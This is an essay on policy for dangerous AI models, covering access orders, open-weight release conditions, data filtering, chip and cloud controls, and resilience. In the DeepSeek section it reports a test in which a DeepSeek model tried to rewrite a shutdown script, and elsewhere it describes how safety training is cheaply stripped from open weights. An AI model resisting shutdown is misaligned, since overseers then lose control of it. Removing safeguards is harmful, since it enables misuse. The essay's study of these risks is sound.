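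A national agency can correct for that, and it may know things about Russian or Chinese intelligence that no company does. But an agency is accountable only when people can see what it decided and why. Commerce sent its order in secret, and the White House denied deciding anything about GPT-5.6. The US government also lacked the power to achieve its stated aim. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that repeated Fable's demonstration, comes from Beijing, so Lutnick could not have withdrawn it from Chinese or Russian officers.

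Only an international body could cover American and Chinese developers together, but none has the power to restrict access to a model. A body that needed every member's agreement would be slow. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to fix their faulty wording on intrusion software, while open-weight models matched Mythos Preview within about five months. Shared testing is more realistic for now. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 together without a new treaty, and several governments could use the same results even if each made its own decision.

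The most defensible arrangement is therefore for developers to choose individual users and for a national agency to be able to overrule them under published criteria, with independent review. This wouldn't work against a foreign developer that publishes its weights, but neither would giving the decision to anyone else.

### What the rules cover in December 2026

American federal policy on new models is still voluntary. The main document is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for developing or distributing models. Ten days after Trump signed it, however, the Commerce Department required a licence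 for two models.

The executive order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to create secret tests of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to design a voluntary framework that lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials finished the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies therefore can't look up what would trigger a request like the one to OpenAI.

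On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors may find that a company's safeguards are weak, but the accord is not legally binding, and hiring auditors doesn't determine who may use a model.

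California's law on frontier developers is binding but mostly concerns disclosure, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. This power over access has a published legal basis, but it covers only the European market and concerns whether a model is on sale, not which customers should have it. In the United States, an agency that wants to keep people from using a hosted model still has to rely on the disputed export rules or ask the company to cooperate.

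## What can still slow the spread of a model's weights?

A company can refuse customers only while it controls the model's weights, so most measures that slow the spread have to come before release. A developer can also build some protection into the weights, and governments still have a little influence over the chips and services people use to run the model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for trying to slow the spread. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they do with nuclear material. Under their nonproliferation plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their weights from theft, and companies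 would build safeguards into their models and services.

The chip tracking would work like a property register. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the records placed them. A chip could also determine which country it was in by timing signals from several landmarks, and switch itself off if it was in the wrong country.

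Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any of these measures to work perfectly, and they say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution". They want it to give governments time to make society harder to attack. They justify the emphasis on chips with a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But that correlation supports controlling who can train the best model more than it supports controlling who can run last year's, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given score.

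### Security against theft and copying

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect weights from well-funded terrorist groups and from their own employees, some of whom might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. They don't ask for protection against the most capable states. Closing every route to those states' spies could take years, and American companies would lose many of the researchers they depend on, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most of them. They also consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. This priority makes sense for biology but less for hacking, where states are among the most active attackers.

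The practical measures are mostly ordinary security. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, includes encrypting weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff and guarding against insiders. It exempts any model weaker than an open-weight model already on the market, presumably because a thief could download something better. Security like this barely affects customers, and a company can adopt it whatever other countries do. Its benefit largely ends when somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

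Developers can also make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and blocking accounts that seem to be collecting answers for training. This delays rival developers, though nobody has measured by how much, and a determined rival can spread its requests over many accounts. These measures also wouldn't stop a developer that improves its models by other means, as Z.AI says it did with GLM-5.3.

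### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

A developer that intends to publish its models' weights can still decide which models to publish and what tests they must pass first. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which normally publishes its weights, set out in a 12-page document when it would withhold them. The document reaffirmed the company's commitment to open weights but required separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

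DeepSeek would compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The results would determine which of three tiers the model falls into.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedures |
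| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | An analysis of whether it crosses set red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without outer safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a documented safety margin |

Testing a model without its provider's filters matters because those filters don't come with the downloaded weights. ChinaTechNews reports that the safety group Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would tamper with a script meant to shut it down. The model tried to rewrite the script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

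The tiers are relative, however, so they loosen as other developers publish stronger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, so a DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi would now count as L1, and DeepSeek could release it under standard procedures. Few open-weight models would reach L3 for hacking, since they still trail the leading closed models. The policy would mainly slow DeepSeek when it was about to be the first to publish a capability. A delay does the most good then, but only if no rival publishes first.

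The company would also be judging itself, through a committee of at least seven members from teams that include management, safety, legal and product. The committee may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analyses.

It isn't clear whether the policy is still in force. On 4 December the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and described its contents from copies users had saved. The article also reports that Alibaba and Tencent had recently promised to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. If these companies keep their word, Chinese open-weight models may become less useful to attackers without any order from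 Beijing.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it ran a tougher test than the one DeepSeek describes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and who could retrain a published model but not train one like it from scratch. They then played the attacker by retraining the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's best training methods.

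The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the level the company calls "High", which in biology means giving novices significant help in creating known threats. On the company's own biology tests, the retrained model beat the closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. The retrained model also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In tests by an outside group, SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web browsing.

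OpenAI built the most dangerous altered version of its model that it could, then tested that version. This is the right kind of test for open weights, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. A test that removes only the outer filters leaves the trained refusals in place, but an attacker can remove those cheaply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight model for under $200. They conclude that we can learn little about altered versions by testing the published model, and nobody has to test those versions before using them.

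But OpenAI tested against methods that existed in 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods. It also compared its retrained gpt-oss with other open-weight models that it hadn't retrained, which probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. And gpt-oss passed partly because it was less capable than the best models. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology. A developer that applied the same standard to its best model might well have to keep it closed.

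### Could governments set the conditions?

Voluntary conditions bind only the companies that adopt them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Such a narrow ban would not affect most open-weight models, but it would fail if a single country permitted publication.

China matters most here because, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on publication would withhold relatively little. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided whether to limit them. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. Chinese rules on generative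 AI likewise give equal weight to development and security. DeepSeek's document suggests that at least one leading Chinese company saw a need for limits.

In the United States, a ban would also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In 2024 a US government agency reviewed the evidence and found it did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it advised the government to prepare to act later. Models in 2026 are much more capable, so the agency's conclusion needs a new review.

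*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the blog of Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web project Drupal, argues that a government should block the release of a model's weights only on extraordinary evidence, and only if safeguards in products and rules on use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. A government would struggle to meet that standard for hacking once similar weights were public. It might meet it for a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because the harm could be enormous and a safeguard in someone else's product would not restrict the use of a downloaded copy.

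### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can recover it. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so there is less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

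Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list taken from biology texts. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total. In a less strict version, during the last stage of training, they used a small classifier to remove only the flagged documents it classified as dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

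To avoid handling real weapons information, the researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse on these questions and no worse on general tests. They also resisted attacks that trained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 steps. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack.

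That is a large improvement, but the attacks were small compared with what a well-funded group could mount. By a common rule of thumb, processing 300 million tokens with a model this small takes less than a day on one high-end chip. The experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work against the attacker that OpenAI imagined, or in a model hundreds of times larger. The test questions were also only a proxy for the knowledge that matters.

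Filtering doesn't stop a model from using documents that a user pastes in or a search engine finds. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem with "circuit breaking", a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. The protection should therefore last longer against people who don't know what to look for than against specialists, who need the model less.

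OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only part of the hazardous training data doesn't work. The company filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. After the same retraining to remove refusals, the model did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability, and about as well as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset may still leave a large model enough examples to learn from.

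Filtering makes a model less useful to biologists, since some of the deleted material also helps people develop vaccines. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the filtered model and hosting an unfiltered one for vetted scientists. Filtering is much less promising for hacking, which draws on general programming skill. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel therefore call for common standards and preparation across society alongside technical safeguards.

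### Chips

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls have worked much better on physical goods than on software and data. The government can stop a crate of chips at a port, but not a file that thousands of people have already copied. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting weights reflected this by exempting open-weight models and covering only closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoints are the things people need to train or run a model but can't download.

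Restricting access to chips is the best candidate for slowing the spread. Since 2022 the United States has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. These controls don't need China's consent, but they would fail if one of the few supplier countries dropped out.

Chip export controls mainly delay developers that want to train the next leading model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but DeepSeek still released highly competitive open-weight models, partly because developers can compensate with more efficient methods. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that the controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting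 American lead. The four-to-seven-month lag on hacking arose while the controls were in force. It might have been shorter without them, but they evidently haven't extended it to years.

The controls also have large gaps. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China legally buys large numbers of advanced AI chips and gets around the restrictions on other chips by renting computing power from cloud companies. Closing these gaps might lengthen the delay for China's next models, but it would do almost nothing to stop someone from running Kimi K3.1 Pro on a few rented machines.

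### Clouds and hosting sites

Cloud companies are a better place to control who runs a model, at least for now. Few criminals own enough chips to run the largest open-weight models, so most will have to rent them. Governments could require cloud companies to verify customers' identities and report signs of an attack. A proposed American rule would have required these companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models, but it never took effect.

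Such duties would delay people who can't afford their own hardware, until the same capability fits on a machine they can buy. Toner estimated that this would take a couple of years. Legitimate customers would have to prove their identity, and might lose privacy if the company inspected their work. Attackers could use stolen accounts or move to a cloud in a country with no such rule. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a post on the competition law and economics blog Truth on the Market, nevertheless favors concentrating on companies that provide access to models and dropping export controls that miss their aims.

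Websites that host models for download are a weaker chokepoint. They could refuse versions that someone has deliberately stripped of safeguards, which would deter casual users. But Toh and Jain note that the public sites hold millions of models, many of them altered copies of a few originals, and people can alter a removed file and upload it again. A foreign site can also keep offering the original file.

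In September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to the legal site Lawfare. Liability for hosting might push American businesses towards domestic models, but it wouldn't affect anyone who had already downloaded Kimi K3 or who used a foreign host. It would hardly affect an attacker, but a small company that relied on an American host would have to rebuild its product.

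Restrictions on closed models can also help open ones find customers. Lawfare reported that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and advertised the model as free of borders. The order can't have caused Z.AI to build the model, but it made the model easier to market.

### Liability

Legal liability can delay an attacker indirectly, by making developers pay for some of the harm their models help to cause and so giving them a reason to be more careful. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a developer be presumed partly responsible if somebody uses its model to cause severe harm, such as by making a weapon of mass destruction. They prefer liability to licensing because good safeguards change every year and few agencies know enough to specify them.

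The rule suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. A provider can show what it refused and when it closed an account, but the developer of an open-weight model often can't tell whether anyone used it in an attack. Victims may not be able to tell either, so many claims would be hard to prove. No court award would cover the damage from a pandemic, and a small company that an ordinary lawsuit could bankrupt has little more reason to be careful because a larger award is possible.

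Buytaert's principle that responsibility should follow control suggests a fairer division. The developer would answer for what it tested and published, and the person who removed the safeguards would answer for removing them. A company that runs the altered model would answer for the customers it serves. Tech Policy Press takes a similar middle position, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but rejecting any exemption from duties to reduce risk. Courts would still have trouble enforcing a ruling against a foreign developer with no assets in their country, and a rule that deterred only domestic developers could leave users with models from less careful foreign ones.

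The options compare roughly as follows. Few of the delays have been measured, so the durations are estimates.

| Option | Whom it delays | Roughly how long | Cost to legitimate users | If one major country stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Criminals and insiders, less so top states | Until someone publishes an equivalent, recently months for hacking | Very small | Still protects the models it covers |
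| Limiting distillation | Rival developers | Weeks to months | Some researchers lose access | Still works on the provider's own model |
| Conditions for publishing | Everyone without hosted access or a substitute | Until a rival publishes | No local copy of the best models | Largely fails |
| Filtering data | Mainly novices in biology | Longer than other built-in safeguards, unless they find the missing material | Less help for some biologists | Fails once someone publishes an unfiltered equivalent |
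| Chip controls | Developers of new leading models | Months | Higher prices and lost sales | Works without China, but not without key suppliers |
| Cloud duties | People without their own hardware | Up to a couple of years | Identity checks, less privacy | Customers can move abroad |
| Duties on download sites | Casual users | Briefly | Mistaken removals | Largely fails |
| Liability | Nobody directly | Only affects future releases | Fewer and costlier releases | Misses foreign developers |

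### What people would lose without open weights

One argument for open weights is that a hospital or a law firm can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending any data to an outside company. It also keeps the model if the provider goes out of business or a government cuts off access, as happened to Fable's users in June. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the most capable models, accept these benefits and add others, such as adapting models to neglected languages and making it easier for new companies to compete.

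Open weights also let outsiders check a model without the developer's permission. For the filtering experiments, researchers had to be able to alter models as an attacker would, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could continue the work. A provider can give selected researchers similar access, but it then chooses who examines its model.

Hedlin also argues in Just Security that when developers around the world adapt and share open models, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to decide who leads. Hedlin concludes that the United States should develop safer open-weight models of its own. That would help if people who need an open model chose one whose developer had filtered the training data and tested the model properly. But attackers would choose the most useful model available, so a safer American one wouldn't restrain them.

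Most of these benefits don't require the newest and most dangerous model. Toh and Jain propose publishing models for education, giving registered users stronger ones, and keeping the most capable on controlled services. A university that gets a model's weights six months late loses much less than one that never gets them. Security teams are the hardest case because they may need the strongest model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on it.

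A safe harbour could preserve more of these benefits while still encouraging developers to be careful. The law would protect a developer from some claims if it took specified steps before publishing, such as retraining the model as an attacker might, filtering the data, releasing it in stages and disclosing the results. A small developer would know what it had to do, which it can't know under an open-ended threat of lawsuits. But the required tests would need regular updating and would have to be affordable for developers that lack OpenAI's training tools. The protection should lapse if a developer hid a bad result, or published a model that it knew could give a novice serious help with a pathogen.

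Researchers need a different kind of safe harbour. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test hosted models in good faith. This would give outsiders some of the freedom they have to investigate open-weight models, without releasing the weights.

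## What protects people whoever has the model?

Filters, licences and chip controls stop working against a capability once enough people have it. A hospital with tested backups is safer whether its attacker used Mythos 5, a stolen copy or a free download. Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of protection adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a capability while treating its existence and spread as fixed. They compare it with climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build defences against the warming they fail to prevent.

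### One attack, from the first email to the foreign buyer

Adaptation can work at three points. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues use the example throughout of a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick particular people into giving away access. The targets work for an arms manufacturer, and the criminal hopes to sell its secrets to a foreign government.

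To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the police can make punishment likely enough to deter some criminals. To defend against it, the company can train staff to recognise such emails, install software that flags them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones can mislead the buyer. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, because stolen plans are often of little use without people who understand them.

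None of these measures depends on which model wrote the emails. They also don't all have to work. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million. If avoidance cuts the attempts to 70, defence cuts the success rate to 4%, and remedies halve the cost of each break-in, the total falls to $1.4 million. If the training and the warning software turn out to be useless, the total is still only $3.5 million. (These numbers are invented, and real layers can fail together, for instance when the thief is an employee who knows which files are false.)

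Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They don't offer it as a replacement for controls on models. For example, they recommend that companies release models in stages so that people have more time to adapt.

### The argument against relying on nonproliferation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of controls. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Chips are a partial bottleneck when a model is being trained, but not once people can download it.

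A government that still wants to keep a capability from spreading must therefore keep adding controls. It might begin with voluntary tests before release, then license models and ban the publication of weights, and finally restrict where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour the first steps to say where they would stop. They also expect calls for control to return with every new digital technology, so that governments respond to one danger and end up with permanent power over what people may build and publish.

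Their last objection is that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, that control could fail for everyone at once, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. Resilience spreads the defences over many organisations, so one hospital's failure doesn't expose another.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic lends some support to the warning about escalation, since the White House had only just disclaimed any power to license models. Anthropic, however, loosened its own restriction over time, giving more people access every few months. A restriction meant to be temporary is less likely to escalate than one meant to be permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they object to relying on it alone.

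### Why governments put it off

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments haven't already paid for resilience, despite its usefulness, because it needs many people to act together. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to build warning systems and get the warnings to thousands of schools and water companies. In the United States, decades of added procedures and veto points have made this kind of work slow. A president acting alone can restrict an AI company quickly, and doing so feels fair because the burden falls on the business that created the risk.

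Another, simpler reason is probably that nobody notices an attack that a new backup system prevented, so the official who paid for the system gets little credit.

Protections like these can be slow to arrive. The US policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA came out 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. That delay alone is more than twice the longest recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking.

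This explanation is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's own recommendation. If governments are bad at resilience for reasons that go back decades, they are unlikely to become good at it within a few months of a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments that fail to build resilience will be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures. That may be true, and it is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show that resilience will be in place in time.

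### What biology still demands of an attacker

How much protection the need for practical skill gives is in dispute, and the best evidence comes from a trial in a real laboratory.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, and the other half had only the ordinary internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

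The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. People with AI also got further through the procedures at almost every stage. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

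There is good reason to doubt that the result holds for today's models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had gone wrong at a step that needed no manual skill, where the models often gave bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. So part of the apparent skill barrier was a limit of the 2025 models, and trials of newer models could find a larger effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since users will get better at questioning the models and developers will build easier tools.

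AI already helps novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that people with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise poor answers. A trial of novices may therefore leave out the people of most concern.

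But Hong and colleagues also provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial did not test buying supplies or setting up a laboratory. A real attacker would have to do both, and these are the steps that governments can most easily make harder, whatever models learn to do.

### How far the law requires DNA screening

Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, by the American think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best chokepoint in biology at present, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic relies on it and only a few suppliers can make the complex pieces.

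IFP estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers would have to screen orders before the risk fell meaningfully. The figure can be below 100% as long as attackers can't tell which suppliers don't screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker choosing a supplier at random would fail about 72% of the time and would risk a police investigation.

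As of December 2026, no US law requires every supplier to screen. The policy that the White House issued on 5 November binds people who receive federal money for life-science research, and takes full effect in October 2027. They must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI lists what these suppliers have to do:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the standards agency NIST has checked
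- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

A researcher who violates the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The rules are much stronger than the voluntary system they replace. New benchtop machines must also block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised.

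The policy still has large gaps. A privately funded laboratory can buy from anyone, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Biosecurity experts described other gaps in interviews with *Science*, which 王 (2026) relays in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy leaves out the many machines already in laboratories, since it encourages makers to take them back but does not require it. Gronvall also noted that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for its new duties.

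Congress could close the biggest gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. If neither becomes law before a new Congress meets in January 2027, sponsors will have to start again. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for it alongside American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies give up very little by supporting a rule for another industry, but the manufacturers would have to follow it.

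Other countries are no further ahead. Big Think reported in spring 2026 that Britain's guidance was voluntary and the EU's rules were still a proposal. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

Screening also has to keep up with technology. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that lists of known sequences will probably miss future threats designed with AI, and NTI wants Congress to have screening software tested against such designs. IFP's *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers* expects the machines to become more capable and easier to get, and recommends certifying their security. Physical chokepoints also weaken over time, though probably more slowly than those in software.

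Mandatory screening of DNA orders doesn't fit clearly on either side of Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between resilience and "extraordinary" intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts before harm occurs, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Screening does the first two, and they recommend it anyway. The better reason to prefer it to restricting models is that it burdens honest users so little. A biologist whose order passes the check still gets the DNA, while a model that refuses her question gives her no help.

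### When prevention fails

Disease surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment work against an outbreak whatever caused it, so money spent on them isn't wasted if no attack ever comes. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for that reason. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States should plan for detection, attribution (working out who was responsible) and response as well as prevention. It says COVID-19 exposed failures in existing disease monitoring. Better attribution could also deter some attackers.

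Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every week, an outbreak detected three weeks sooner is an eighth of the size. Health authorities can look for new pathogens in sewage and patient samples, but they need laboratories that do this constantly, even in years without an outbreak.

A vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to arrive. In 2020, almost eleven months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genome and Britain's approval of the first fully tested vaccine, which was very fast by earlier standards. Governments can shorten the next wait by paying for factories and trial networks in advance, but they can't stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has seen. A good reusable respirator filters out an unknown airborne virus as well as a familiar one, so governments can stockpile respirators before an outbreak and people can use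 them from the first day. For nurses, power-plant operators and others who can't stay at home, respirators may be the only protection in the early months.

### Software, and the places that depend on it

In cybersecurity, the most obvious gap is the shortage of people to repair open-source software, which left more than 4,000 of the flaws Anthropic reported without a known fix in November. The cost of fixing them would be small for a government. If each repair took an engineer two days, clearing the backlog would take about 40 years of one engineer's work, or $8 million at $200,000 a year. The true cost would be higher, because some flaws are hard to fix and a newcomer needs time to learn a program. Still, $8 million is less than a quarter of the $35 million in computing credits Anthropic announced in August. Since 2022, Germany has had a public fund that pays for work on widely used open-source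 software, and other governments could copy it.

People also need to install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. Automatic updates are the best way to do this on phones and office computers. They are riskier for a hospital scanner or a power station's control system, where a bad update can do harm, so operators need spare equipment to test updates on and a quick way to undo them.

Many of these organisations also run systems so old that their makers no longer publish fixes. Replacing them takes years and a lot of money. In the meantime, the organisations can disconnect the old systems from the internet, or separate them from the rest of the network so that a break-in doesn't spread.

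Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to get the help that large technology companies already have, including friendly experts who attack their systems with AI and report what they find. They would also pay outside researchers for finding flaws beyond tech companies' products. This would help, but a school that can't repair the flaws it already knows about won't gain much from learning about more. It may gain more from a security team shared by fifty schools, with the authority to change their systems.

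Some of the best measures reduce the harm done by a successful attack. Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup power for hospitals, rehearsals for restarting an electricity grid, and compensation that spreads the cost of an attack. A hospital that can restore its records in a day from copies the attacker can't reach has much less reason to pay a ransom.

Public action on these protections is mostly at the proposal stage. Starks (2026) reported in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* that members of both parties introduced a bill in September 2026 that would direct the US cybersecurity agency to strengthen protection for biotechnology companies. The administration had proposed cutting that agency's budget.

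### Where resilience runs out

Resilience works badly when an attack is faster than the response. A contagious virus could reach most countries before any vaccine existed, and an attacker could use an unknown software flaw against thousands of companies on the same day, before a patch was available. Preparation can still reduce the damage, but much of the harm would come before the response. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and the British and American testing institutes now consider a major terrorist attack that uses AI a credible possibility.

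Several threats at once would strain the same few institutions. NIST has to write the standards for DNA screening and test the software, with no guarantee of extra money. It also houses CAISI and is responsible for the post-quantum encryption standards that organisations are now hurrying to adopt. A hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since money it spends on new computers this year can't also go to masks. If a criminal locked the hospital's records during an epidemic, the two events together would do far more harm than either alone.

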